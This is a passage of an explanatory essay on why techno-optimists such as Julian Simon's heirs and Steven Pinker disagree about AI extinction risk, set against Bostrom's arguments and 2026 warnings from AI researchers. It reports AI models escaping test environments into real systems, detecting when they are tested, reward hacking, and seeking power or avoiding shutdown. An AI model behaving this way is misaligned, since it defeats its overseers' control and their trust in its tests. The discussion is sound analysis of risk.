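# Why techno-optimists disagree about existential risk from AI

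## The argument that AI could end humanity, and the optimists it divided

According to the AI-risk argument, AI much more capable than people could escape their control and kill or permanently disempower them. Philosophers and computer scientists set out the argument's main steps well before today's AI systems existed. In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) recounts. By September 2026, US senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on AI far more capable than people, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

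Many people on both sides of the argument expect technology to bring abundance. *AI 2027*, a forecast whose co-authors include the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, has an ending in which AI cures most diseases and ends poverty, then kills almost everyone in 2030 with biological weapons. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) retells that ending in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* as an example of the thinking he rejects. Pinker also champions progress, and his book-length defence of it, *Enlightenment Now* (2018), sets out doubts about such scenarios. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), he told Alexander "We agree on almost everything" but called most of the extinction scenarios "preposterous".

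### The argument in five steps

1. AI can come to exceed human ability by a wide margin in nearly every field.
2. Great ability does not guarantee goals that are good for people.
3. Most goals give a capable system a reason to acquire power and to avoid shutdown.
4. People's attempts to control such a system may fail.
5. That failure could be irreversible.

The AI-risk argument concerns AI with goals of its own. Its steps leave out misuse, such as a terrorist using AI to design a pathogen. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) treats misuse and accidents as one pathway to extinction and AI with its own goals as another, which is more prominent in the literature.

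Step 1 concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. The computer scientist I. J. Good gave the classic reason for expecting it in 1965. A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could build a better one, which could build a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", but the step does not depend on one. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) argues from the trend: GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, later models will be more intelligent again, and nobody has a compelling reason to think the limit is at the human level. Speed matters more in later steps, because a slow climb would give engineers years to find and correct mistakes, while an explosion might give them months.

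The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave step 2 its standard form, the orthogonality thesis. It says that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A machine with the greatest possible skill at these could devote it to counting the grains of sand on a Philippine island. According to an older view, which *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) traces to Kant, a more rational being would also understand morality better and act on it. Bostrom replies that even if this is true of fully rational beings, a machine might plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty moral understanding requires.

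The thesis is only about what is possible. To show that the danger is likely, the argument also needs alignment to be hard. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. In an example from Brookings, developers trained a program to win a computer race by rewarding it for points, but it learned to circle the course collecting points without finishing. Such a mistake is harmless in a game, but advocates of the argument expect the same kind of mistake in systems that run laboratories, companies and weapons.

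Step 3 rests on what Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. Some things are useful for almost any purpose, so agents with very different purposes will tend to pursue them. A system cannot finish its task if someone switches it off or rewrites its goals, and extra resources help with most tasks. None of this requires a survival instinct. Bostrom compares it to filing tax returns, which people do without any "drive" to file, because not filing would get in the way of other things they want.

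One speaker in *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the reasoning behind opinions on AI risk, argues that evolution produced self-preservation because it helped animals survive, so whether a machine has it depends on the machine's design. Bostrom agrees that designers could build a machine that doesn't value its survival for its own sake, but he expects that under a fairly wide range of conditions it would still preserve itself as a means to its goals. His reasoning assumes that those goals extend some way into the future. Reliably building systems without such goals would answer step 3, but nobody has shown that commercially useful agents can do without them.

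There is recent evidence on step 4. In the summer of 2026, two leading AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, disclosed within about a week of each other that models under test had escaped their test environments and entered real computer systems without permission (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, Associated Press). The escapes are worrying because the models were well short of superintelligence. But both companies found out and paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and guardrails, so the episodes are equally an example of recovery.

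Step 5 turns an accident into an existential risk, a term Bostrom (2002) introduced in *Existential Risks*. Bostrom sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity (endurable or terminal). Car theft, for example, is personal and endurable, while genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is both global and terminal. Its outcome would either wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom counts a conventional world war as endurable despite the deaths it would cause, because humanity could eventually recover. A future in which everyone lives on under machines that never give back control would qualify as existential even though nobody had died. Bostrom also argues that people usually learn to manage danger by trial and error, which has not prepared them for existential risks.

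The definition rests on an optimist's assumptions. Bostrom's categories of disaster include one in which human life continues but never develops into "posthumanity", and LessWrong's *Existential risk* quotes the Oxford institute he founded as explaining that "humanity" here does not mean the biological species. Only someone with high hopes for how technology could change people would call it a catastrophe if they stayed as they are indefinitely. In 2002 Bostrom still ranked badly programmed superintelligence fourth among the sudden ways the world could end, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a simulation in which people might be living.

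The conclusion needs all five steps, so a sceptic can challenge it by doubting any of them. In the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress*, Daniel Castro lists a similar sequence and objects that researchers have demonstrated only pieces of it, in controlled settings. The summer's break-ins happened outside controlled settings, but they were also only one piece of the sequence. Reasonable people can reach very different estimates without thinking any single step absurd. Someone who gives each step a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, arrives at 59% for all five, while someone who gives each step 50% arrives at about 3%.

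### Four traditions of optimism

Resource optimism comes from the economist Julian Simon, whose 1981 book *The Ultimate Resource* is named for human ingenuity. Simon argued that shortages raise prices, high prices lead people to look for new supplies and substitutes, and the search usually leaves everyone better off than before the shortage.

Rational optimism takes its name from *The Rational Optimist* (2010) by the science writer Matt Ridley, who traced prosperity to exchange, which lets people specialise and combine their ideas. Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* made a related case from long-run data on health, wealth and violence, and credited the improvements to reason, science and humanism.

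Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and limited intelligence. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in a 1957 essay, and the philosopher Max More set out the modern movement's programme in "Transhumanism: Toward a Futurist Philosophy" (1990). More looked forward to people reaching a posthuman condition through reason and science.

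Progress studies began with a 2019 article in *The Atlantic*, "We Need a New Science of Progress", by the entrepreneur Patrick Collison and the economist Tyler Cowen. They proposed that scholars study which institutions, cultures and policies have produced progress, with the aim of getting more of it.

These four traditions share some members and sympathies. Marginal Revolution, the blog Cowen writes with fellow economist Alex Tabarrok, reprinted Pinker's 2023 criticism of the AI-risk argument with the comment "my view is not far from his" (*Steven Pinker on existential risk*, 2023). Accelerationist movements, which want AI developed faster or want some kinds of technology to advance faster than others, grew alongside the four traditions in the 2020s.

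A concerned optimist expects technology to bring great benefits but also treats extinction from AI as a serious possibility. A sceptical optimist expects the same benefits but considers the risk of extinction from AI negligible or too speculative to act on. Some techno-optimist traditions lean towards one side, but people within the same tradition also disagree. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* notes that both camps in the dispute over superintelligence sympathise with transhumanist ideas about humanity surviving in another physical form. The scientists who made modern AI possible are also divided. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on deep learning. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that Hinton and Bengio now campaign about the danger, while LeCun, who runs an AI company, says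 he isn't worried.

The same person can also be both hopeful and fearful about AI. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. Of these, 68% thought good outcomes from AI at or above the human level were more likely than bad ones, and 48% of those net optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. These answers make it hard to treat concern about extinction as a form of pessimism, though the survey predates the systems now in use and is a poor guide to what researchers think today.

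### The warnings of September 2026

On Tuesday 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said that OpenAI's staff had not taken in the stakes, and that Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" on the theory that no rival would be as responsible, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Coxon also said that models now detect when they are being tested, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. This matters for step 4 because a developer learns less from a system's good behaviour if the system can detect the test. His resignation post drew more than 110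 million views within about a day, according to Axios.

Researchers had left AI companies with warnings before, but this time people who still worked at the company agreed in public. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes posts by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. He put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade" and added that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said that developers have methods to "nudge AIs towards better behavior" but none that can robustly align them. Marks wrote that the plan, insofar as there is one, is for AI systems to become good enough at alignment to align their successors.

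Paul Christiano's warning followed within a day or so. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, had just appointed him to its board and to the committee that oversees safety. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Christiano (2026) restates the AI-risk argument in terms of present engineering. Once AI can do all of AI research, he argues, each improvement yields more and better automated researchers, which make further improvements. Six months of this could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the introduction of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Companies also train their agents by reinforcement learning to obtain as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to undermine human control, seek power and hide what they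 have done. If companies build superintelligence without more robust alignment, Christiano expects people to lose control of it permanently, and "most people could die".

Christiano put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and said these numbers were a way to convey a subjective belief. They were news mainly because the dates were so near. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) described him as a longstanding believer that AI would take off fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. But he had never thought the danger small. Alexander quotes his earlier estimate of a "50/50 chance of doom" soon after AI reaches the human level. That level now looked much closer. In July 2025 Brookings found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research as well as an ordinary human technician.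 Fourteen months later, Christiano noted, OpenAI was predicting that it might be able to fully automate such research within 18 months.

The estimates did not persuade sceptical optimists. Eight days after Coxon's post, Castro wrote for the Center for Data Innovation that Hubinger's 10% had no empirical basis, because no historical record or model exists from which to calculate it. He wanted more testing, monitoring and alignment research, and thought more capable AI would help with all of them. Christiano does not claim to have a precise model either. So the two agree that nobody has measured the risk, but disagree about what to do when it can't be measured.

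### The premises in dispute

Optimists who accept much of the same evidence still differ on four premises. One concerns resilience, a society's capacity to absorb harm, recover and learn from it. Past technologies caused accidents that people survived and then learned to prevent, and optimists disagree about whether people could survive and learn from mistakes with AI in the same way.

Substitutability is how easily one input to production can replace another. In arguing for abundance, Simon treated the human mind as the one resource without a substitute. His intellectual heirs have not settled whether a machine could be that substitute, or what would happen to people if it were.

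Optimists also disagree about whether people could keep pace with AI, perhaps by merging with it, and whether it would be a loss if machines succeeded them. Even people who agreed on the probability of extinction could disagree about how much risk to accept for faster growth and earlier cures.

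## Resource optimists: Julian Simon's argument and its heirs

Julian Simon began his career worried about overpopulation. He later described his younger self as a "card-carrying antigrowth, anti-population zealot", as Aligica (2009) recounts in *Julian Simon and the “Limits to Growth” Neo-Malthusianism*. According to David Henderson's biography of Simon for Econlib, he then read *Scarcity and Growth* (1963), in which the economists Harold Barnett and Chandler Morse showed that the cost of producing a unit of mineral output had fallen "rapidly and persistently" between 1890 and 1957. This was puzzling because miners take the richest deposits first, which should make each further ton more expensive to produce. Simon spent much of his career, until his death in 1998, explaining why costs usually fall instead.

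### How a shortage can leave people richer

Simon set out his explanation in the second edition of *The Ultimate Resource*, which he drafted in 1993. As population and incomes grow, people want more copper, so its price rises. The higher price makes it worthwhile to look for new deposits, work poorer ores, recycle scrap, use less and try other materials. Most people who try these things fail, at their own expense. A few succeed, others copy them, and the price ends up lower than it was before the shortage. Simon's favourite example was energy, where people moved from wood to coal, then to oil and nuclear power.

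Most economists would accept that a high price draws out new supply. Simon made the stronger claim that people end up better off than if the shortage had never happened. His claim depends on the fact that knowledge, unlike copper, isn't used up, so a better way of extracting copper stays available to everyone after the shortage has passed. Simon thought the gain in any one case was small. He guessed that each step backward led to "1.0001 steps forward, or thereabouts", which adds up over centuries.

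Simon measured scarcity by price, preferably compared with wages, and thought the physical quantity in the ground was irrelevant. Henderson's biography uses iron as an example. In 1950, known reserves were an estimated 19 billion tons, and over the next 30 years people smelted 11 billion tons from them. Yet known reserves had grown to 93 billion tons by 1980, and to about 200 billion by 2024. In *Why Are Material-Technical Resource Forecasts So Often Wrong?*, a chapter of the same book, Simon compares known reserves to the stock in a shop. A shop keeps more stock as it grows, and mining companies likewise look for more ore when they expect to sell more.

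### Why Simon called resources infinite

People usually want copper for what it does, such as carrying electricity or a telephone call, and other materials may do that as well or better. A commentary from FEE, a free-market educational foundation, gives the example of fibre-optic cable, which is made from sand and carries thousands of times as much data as copper for a fraction of the cost. Nobody can count the future ways of supplying such a service, because people haven't invented them yet. So Simon held that resources aren't finite in any useful economic sense.

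Simon resisted calling resources finite. In an article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank where he was a senior fellow, he refused to concede even that the world had only seven billion years of energy left, because a critic would then reason backwards to a shortage next year. That is a reason to avoid the word "finite" in an argument, but it doesn't show that the physical supply is unlimited. His considered position was more modest. In *My Critics and I*, he denied claiming that anything can replace anything else at a given moment, and said only that substitutes become cheaper and more numerous over time. H. E. Goeller and A. M. Weinberg, whose "principle of 'infinite' substitutability" he quoted with approval, made exceptions for phosphorus, a few trace elements used in farming, and fossil fuels.

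New substitutes come from ideas, and Simon thought ideas came only from human minds. He therefore called people "the ultimate resource": each additional person needed feeding but might also invent something. Judged by price, his measure of scarcity, people were the only important resource becoming scarcer. The price of a cook's or driver's time had risen over the decades in both India and the United States, even though there were more people than ever. A machine that could do mental work more cheaply would disrupt that trend.

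### The bet with Paul Ehrlich

In 1980 Simon offered in the *Social Science Quarterly* to bet $10,000 that the cost of raw materials would not rise in the long run. Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist, accepted. He had predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s and 1980s. Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, chose five metals: chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten.

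The bet covered $200 worth of each metal at September 1980 prices, $1,000 in all. Simon would pay the difference if the same quantities cost more in September 1990, after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich would pay it if they cost less. World population grew by about 850 million over the decade, yet all five metals became cheaper. According to Econlib, prices fell 72% for tin, 57% for tungsten, 40% for chromium, 18% for copper and 3% for nickel. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025), however, shows only a slight fall for chromium.

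Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07. According to Human Progress' *Update on the Five Metals from the Simon–Ehrlich Bet*, the payment reflected an average fall of 36% in the metals' prices. A 36% fall on $1,000 would be only $360, and inflation probably explains the gap. Metals that cost $1,000 in 1980 would have cost roughly $1,600 in 1990 if their prices had kept up with inflation, and 36% of $1,600 is $576.

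The bet would have turned out differently in many other decades. In *Luck or skill?*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010) ran it over all 99 ten-year periods from 1900 to 2008 and found that Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of them, along with 59.5% of the 25-year bets. The decade from 1980 was among the 15 worst for him. These figures are less decisive than they seem, because neighbouring ten-year periods share nine years and the data stop near the top of a commodity boom. Hannah Ritchie, who wrote the Our World in Data analysis, compared each metal's price at the start and end of each calendar decade and found a roughly even split. Kirchner, in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, concludes that the winner depends on both the period and the choice of materials.

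Simon was lucky, but Ritchie argues that ten years was too short to test either man's view. Over more than a century, the inflation-adjusted prices of the five metals have risen and fallen without much of a trend, while annual production has grown 40-fold for copper and 250-fold for nickel. This is strong evidence against Ehrlich's expectation that the world would run short, but weaker evidence for Simon's claim that shortages leave prices lower than before. Simon's claim holds up better when prices are measured against wages, as he preferred, because an hour's work buys far more metal than it did in 1900. But rising wages make nearly everything cheaper in hours of work, so this measure also reflects progress elsewhere in the economy.

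Ehrlich was unmoved and, as Meadows recounts, compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says how well things are going as he passes the 10th floor. The comparison is unfair to Simon on metals, because people can see a shortage coming well in advance, but it is a serious objection to any trend-based forecast about dangers that come without warning.

### The dangers Simon left out

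Simon knew that his argument didn't cover everything, and wrote in the book's conclusion that "war or some new pollution may do us all in". In *The Resourceful Earth* (1984), he and the futurist Herman Kahn separated problems caused by physical conditions, which they expected to become less pressing, from those caused by institutions and politics. He also thought the mechanism worked properly only where people had economic liberty and secure property. His evidence was Korea, Germany and China, three divided nations whose people shared a history and culture but prospered under one system and did badly under the other.

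One chapter of *The Ultimate Resource*, *Population Growth, Natural Resources, and Future Generations*, bears directly on existential risk. Simon imagines a cautious reader who accepts that shortages will probably be solved but wants to avoid even a small chance of disaster. He answers that such caution matters little for minerals, and gives five reasons:

- A mineral shortage doesn't threaten anyone's life, or even their standard of living.
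- People can switch to other materials.
- The shortage develops slowly, which leaves time to change policy.
- The growth that adds to demand also adds to people's ability to cope.
- Nuclear fission can already supply energy at a constant or falling cost.

Elsewhere in the chapter, he described what he called a built-in insurance policy. If a resource did become scarce, that would be a new problem, and people would respond by producing new knowledge. He allowed that this might not happen immediately or without disruption. It can happen only if the disruption leaves people able to do the research. Simon also said that risk was "more crucial" to the argument about pollution than to the one about minerals, so he didn't think his reasons for calm applied everywhere.

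### From copper to AI

Simon's heirs mostly carry over his appeal to history. HumanProgress, a website that Marian Tupy founded at the Cato Institute, continues his accounting of abundance. It calculates that the five metals in Simon's bet have become more abundant since 1900, and that their abundance has grown 36.5% faster than the population. Schlott (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a commentary for Cato, applies the long view to AI. She grants that it threatens to upend how people live, work and even think, but she looks to history for what will follow and concludes that technology makes lives better. The economist Bryan Caplan names specific precedents. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, which explains his wager with a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, he predicts that AI will resemble electricity or the internet and take decades to have its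 full effect.

In *The Amazing Theory of Raw-Material Scarcity*, Simon tells forecasters to ask first whether they have a convincing reason to expect the future to differ from the past. If they don't, and a past trend has a good explanation, they should project it forward. He preferred this to what he called the engineering method, in which forecasters use physical facts to work out what should happen. He pointed out that someone betting on a racehorse learns more from its past races than from a vet's report on its bones.

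But Simon also said when an engineering forecast is needed. A construction firm that has built many small car parks can price the next one from its own records, but a firm with no direct experience of a type of project has to analyse its parts, however unreliable the result. The AI-risk argument is an engineering forecast in this sense, since its five steps are based on how goal-directed systems would behave. Simon's rule favours the historical record if superintelligence would be another technology like electricity, and the analysis if it would be the first of a new kind. A superintelligence's ability to make plans is a fairly convincing reason to doubt the comparison with electricity. That doesn't establish that the engineering forecast is right, and Simon could fairly say that such forecasts had a poor record with minerals.

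### Betting on the end of the world

Caplan shares Simon's taste for public bets. In January 2017, he announced one with Eliezer Yudkowsky, among the earliest and most pessimistic advocates of the AI-risk argument (Caplan 2017). Because a pessimist can't collect on an ordinary bet after human extinction, Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 up front. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by the start of 1 January 2030.

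Under the terms in Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he wins if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth". He would win even if machines had permanently taken control but let people live, an outcome that Bostrom's definition counts as existential. He would also win if someone deliberately used an AI under their control to destroy the world. He remarked that he would have offered the same odds on the world ending from any cause, because he couldn't collect if it ended.

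The bet works only if Caplan pays in advance, which makes it a loan that Yudkowsky needn't repay if everyone dies. Doubling $100 over 13 years is a return of about 5.5% a year after inflation, and Caplan described the deal as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below that level. If money could otherwise earn 2% a year after inflation, Yudkowsky can expect to come out ahead only if he puts the chance of doom by 2030 above about 35%.

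*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) reports that a second person, Greg Colbourn, has taken Caplan's bet, on steeper terms. Caplan pays Colbourn $250 now, and Colbourn owes him $500, adjusted for inflation, in 2030. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes a similar wager running to the end of 2027. It reports that Colbourn once put the chance of doom at about 90% if AI reached the human level, which gave him reason to think the odds were good. Caplan considers the new terms much better for himself because he expects to double his money in under four years. He adds that anyone who took doom seriously would borrow heavily to enjoy the time left, and that he has never met a believer who claimed to be doing so.

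This is a fair challenge to people who are nearly certain of an early end, but it has little force against most concerned optimists. On the terms Colbourn accepted, the loan pays off only for someone who puts the chance of extinction before 2030 at nearly half. Paul Christiano, who puts it at 15% over three years, would expect to lose money on the loan, yet he still thinks the danger serious enough to campaign about. That worried people don't borrow is also weak evidence of what they value. Extra spending money is poor compensation for the death of one's children, so even a large risk might lead a parent to work on preventing it rather than go on holiday.

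Disputes about growth are easier to settle with a bet than disputes about extinction, because the loser can pay whichever side wins, unless extinction follows the growth. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out a wager on whether US real GDP per person will grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that it will, against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. At those odds, MacAskill's side breaks even on average if the chance of such growth is 20%.

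### Would a loss of control set off Simon's mechanism?

Simon's sequence starts with a price, and ordinary AI failures have one. A company whose agents break into other people's computers loses business and may face lawsuits, and its competitors can profit by selling something safer. But the failure in the AI-risk argument might not affect prices beforehand, because a system that behaved well for as long as people could correct it would seem like good value until it stopped obeying. Even a company that saw the danger would bear only a small part of the cost, because it can lose no more than it owns, while everyone else could lose their lives. Simon's general answer to such harms was that people should pay the full cost they impose on others. No court could collect damages after human extinction, so companies would have to pay earlier, perhaps through insurance or penalties for near misses.

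Simon's argument about minerals also relied on speculators. A trader who foresees a copper shortage buys copper now, which raises the price years before the shortage arrives. Nobody can make money in the same way by foreseeing extinction. The closest market signal is the interest rate that Caplan mentions, since people who expected the world to end would save less and borrow more, which would push rates up. But people who expected AI to make them rich would do the same. Nobody could tell from a rise in rates which future to prepare for, and the rise would not reward an engineer who solved alignment.

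The mechanism also takes time to work. Simon's calm about minerals depended on the fact that population growth takes decades to affect the demand for copper. Companies and governments may have years to respond if AI improves gradually, but they might have less time than it takes to open a mine if automated research speeds up progress as sharply as Christiano thinks it could.

Finally, Simon's argument requires people who can respond to the problem. Extinction would leave none. Permanent disempowerment might leave billions of people alive and as inventive as ever, but without the liberty that Simon thought they needed to use their inventiveness. His comparisons of divided nations show how much that liberty matters, but West Germans and South Koreans remained free to show what the other system was missing. A worldwide loss of control would leave no free neighbour to do the same.

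A follower of Simon can reasonably reply that a final loss of control is unlikely to be the first failure. OpenAI and Anthropic added safeguards after the escapes of summer 2026, which is how Simon's sequence begins, with an embarrassing failure in place of a high price. Warnings can start it too. When asked whether prophets of doom might have helped bring about the cleaner environment he celebrated, Simon answered in *Resources and Population*, "Those who warn against real trouble help." He claimed only that people's efforts would probably go on succeeding, not that progress was automatic. More capable AI could also add to those efforts, much as he thought a larger population helped solve the problems it caused.

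The strength of this reply depends on whether small AI failures resemble a catastrophic one. Mild and severe copper shortages differ only in how high the price goes, so whatever relieves a mild one will help with a severe one. But a safeguard that works on AI systems people can outwit may not work on smarter ones. People who expect the early lessons to carry over can apply Simon's optimism to AI with few changes, while those who doubt it can accept everything he wrote about copper and still be afraid. He justified ignoring small chances of disaster on the grounds that a mineral shortage is slow and kills nobody.

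## Rational optimists: Steven Pinker, Matt Ridley and their critics

Rational optimists trust the historical record on human life in general, as Simon trusted it on the price of copper. In *Enlightenment Now*, Steven Pinker charted dozens of long-run trends. World life expectancy rose from about 30 years in the eighteenth century to more than 70, and the share of people in extreme poverty fell from nearly 90% to about 10% in two centuries. Pinker denied that any law of history guaranteed further improvement.

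He also explained why so few people notice improvements. Journalists report sudden events, which are mostly bad, while improvements build up too slowly to make the news. People then judge how common a danger is by how easily they can think of an example, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. Rational optimists therefore distrust vivid warnings and ask for numbers.

Graphs of past trends are little help in judging a danger that has never occurred, such as human extinction. Pinker knew that a clean record isn't proof of safety. No country had used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, yet he treated nuclear war as a serious threat and supported a no-first-use policy. But nuclear weapons existed and physicists understood what they could do, whereas he thought the idea of superintelligence was confused. His reasons had more to do with minds and engineering than with trends.

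### The 2018 case against AI doom

In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker defined intelligence as the ability to find new means of reaching a goal, and argued that the goals themselves come from elsewhere. Natural selection made people ambitious and aggressive because ancestors who competed well for food, mates and status left more descendants. An engineered system has no such history, so Pinker saw no reason why it should have the goal of ruling people. He joked that women were already an example of advanced intelligence without the drive to conquer.

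Like Pinker, Bostrom separates a machine's ability from its goals, in what he calls the orthogonality thesis. Pinker concluded that a very capable machine need not be hostile, while Bostrom drew the conclusion that it need not be friendly. Both conclusions follow from that separation, so the two men disagree about which goals machines will end up with.

Pinker also rejected the idea that intelligence is a "miraculous elixir" that can solve any problem. He argued that knowledge comes from proposing explanations and testing them against the world, and that a faster computer would still need those tests. He scorned thought experiments in which a machine told to maintain the water level behind a dam drowns a town, or one told to make paper clips turns people's bodies into them. Such a machine, he argued, would have to be clever enough to defeat humanity but too stupid to understand a simple request.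 In his view, intelligence includes weighing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker means.

Pinker was probably right that an advanced AI would understand what people want. Alexander points out that recent models can write sonnets and forecast political events, and a system with those skills is unlikely to misunderstand someone who orders paper clips. But an AI could understand a request and still not act as intended, just as a tax lawyer can understand exactly what lawmakers intended and still look for a loophole. Christiano fears this kind of behavior from agents that chase reward.

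Finally, Pinker expected engineers to develop AI step by step, test it before release and keep adjusting it for safety, as they do with other technology. He quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said that civil engineers don't talk about "building bridges that don't fall down", they just call it "building bridges". But Russell, a leading advocate of the AI-risk argument, was describing how AI researchers ought to think. Bridge engineers can also calculate what load a design will bear before anyone drives over it. Samuel Marks has admitted that developers can't robustly align their systems, which suggests that AI companies aren't yet in that position.

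Some of Pinker's early critics shared most of his outlook. In *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?*, Freitas-Groff (2018) defended a "careful and tempered" case for AI safety, which recognised AI's potential for humanity and accepted that the probability of disaster was small. He thought a reasonable person who knew that case would want to spend at least a modest amount on the problem. The philosopher Émile Torres was much harsher, and in *A Detailed Critique of One Section* accused Pinker's chapter on existential threats of misrepresenting ideas, cherry-picking data and misquoting sources. When Torres repeated the attack in the magazine Salon, Pinker replied in *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), published on the biologist Jerry Coyne's blog, Why Evolution Is True. That quarrel was largely about Pinker's scholarship, and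 flaws there would not show whether AI is dangerous.

### A challenge and two letters

Pinker returned to the subject in the autumn of 2026, after Coxon's resignation had put extinction in the news. On 20 September Scott Alexander, annoyed by Pinker's posts on social media, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined six days later in an open letter. He compared the challenge to a duel and said he would fire his pistol into the ground. He wrote that debates with an audience vote were "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", because they reward clever put-downs and reduce a complicated issue to two sides. Like Alexander, he favoured bets, but he thought people should bet on predictions that someone can check.

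The quarrel was partly personal. Alexander had accused Pinker of claiming, or promoting others who claimed, that people who fear AI do so only because they are male, or that their unconventional lives make them untrustworthy. Pinker apologised for any inadvertent offence and replied that an attack on an idea isn't an attack on a person. In his answer of 6 October, Alexander agreed that live debates are bad for finding the truth. He had wanted one anyway, so that he could read Pinker's sentences back to him and ask "Really? *Really?*" after each. Pinker used those words as the heading for the opening of his long essay of 23 November.

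### The nature of intelligence

Pinker's letter listed four arguments, and Alexander began with the one about intelligence. Pinker objected that people who predict doom treat intelligence as a quantity of power and extrapolate it from animals, through dull and clever people, to an all-knowing machine. He argued that any real system is a mechanism "good at solving some problems but not others" and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

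Alexander answered with a list of Pinker's past judgements. In 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had pointed out that GPT-3 couldn't count the trophies on a table after someone put down two and then one more. Alexander predicted that larger models would overcome such failures, and by his account Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 counted the trophies easily. In 2023 Pinker noted that models still couldn't infer that a person alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that progress would be exponential. By October 2026 an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

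The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had described the same difference in temperament in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* (2022), writing that Pinker and Marcus were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. The blunders were a poor guide to later models. This counts against Pinker's judgement of the pace of progress more than against his theory, because any system, however strong, will be better at some problems than others. But the theory fits every outcome, so it is little help in predicting whether the next model will be dangerous.

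Alexander then argued that intelligence does behave like a single quantity. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call this pattern *g*, and Pinker himself has written about it. Researchers have found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds. Successive AI models also improve at translation, poetry and forecasting together, often without special training in each.

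Pinker can accept all of this, because a correlation between abilities doesn't show how high any of them can go or how much power they would bring. Even a superintelligence can't beat a careful child at noughts and crosses, because perfect play always ends in a draw. In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, the commentator Richard Hanania published an email exchange with Pinker that began with Hanania's article on diminishing returns to intelligence. If the gains from extra intelligence shrink quickly in war, politics and business, a machine could be far cleverer than people without being able to overpower them. Alexander's trend in the abilities of GPT models doesn't settle whether the gains shrink in this way.

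But the AI-risk argument doesn't require omniscience. Humans make mistakes and have limited knowledge, yet chimpanzees live at their mercy. Pinker's point about experiments is a stronger argument against a fast takeover. Drugs need trials, and a plan to manipulate a government would need practice on real politicians. Mathematics needs no laboratory, however, and much AI research consists of experiments run on computers. The feedback loop that worries Christiano would start in AI research, where the need for real-world experiments slows progress least.

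In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) divides the outlook of many AI-safety advocates into three claims: that AI will soon automate AI research, that superintelligence will quickly follow, and that it will transform the world very soon after that. Each claim combines a view about direction with a view about speed and scale. GPT's progress is strong evidence about direction, but someone who accepts it can still expect the rest to take decades, which would leave time for the gradual testing Pinker relies on.

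### Power without ambition

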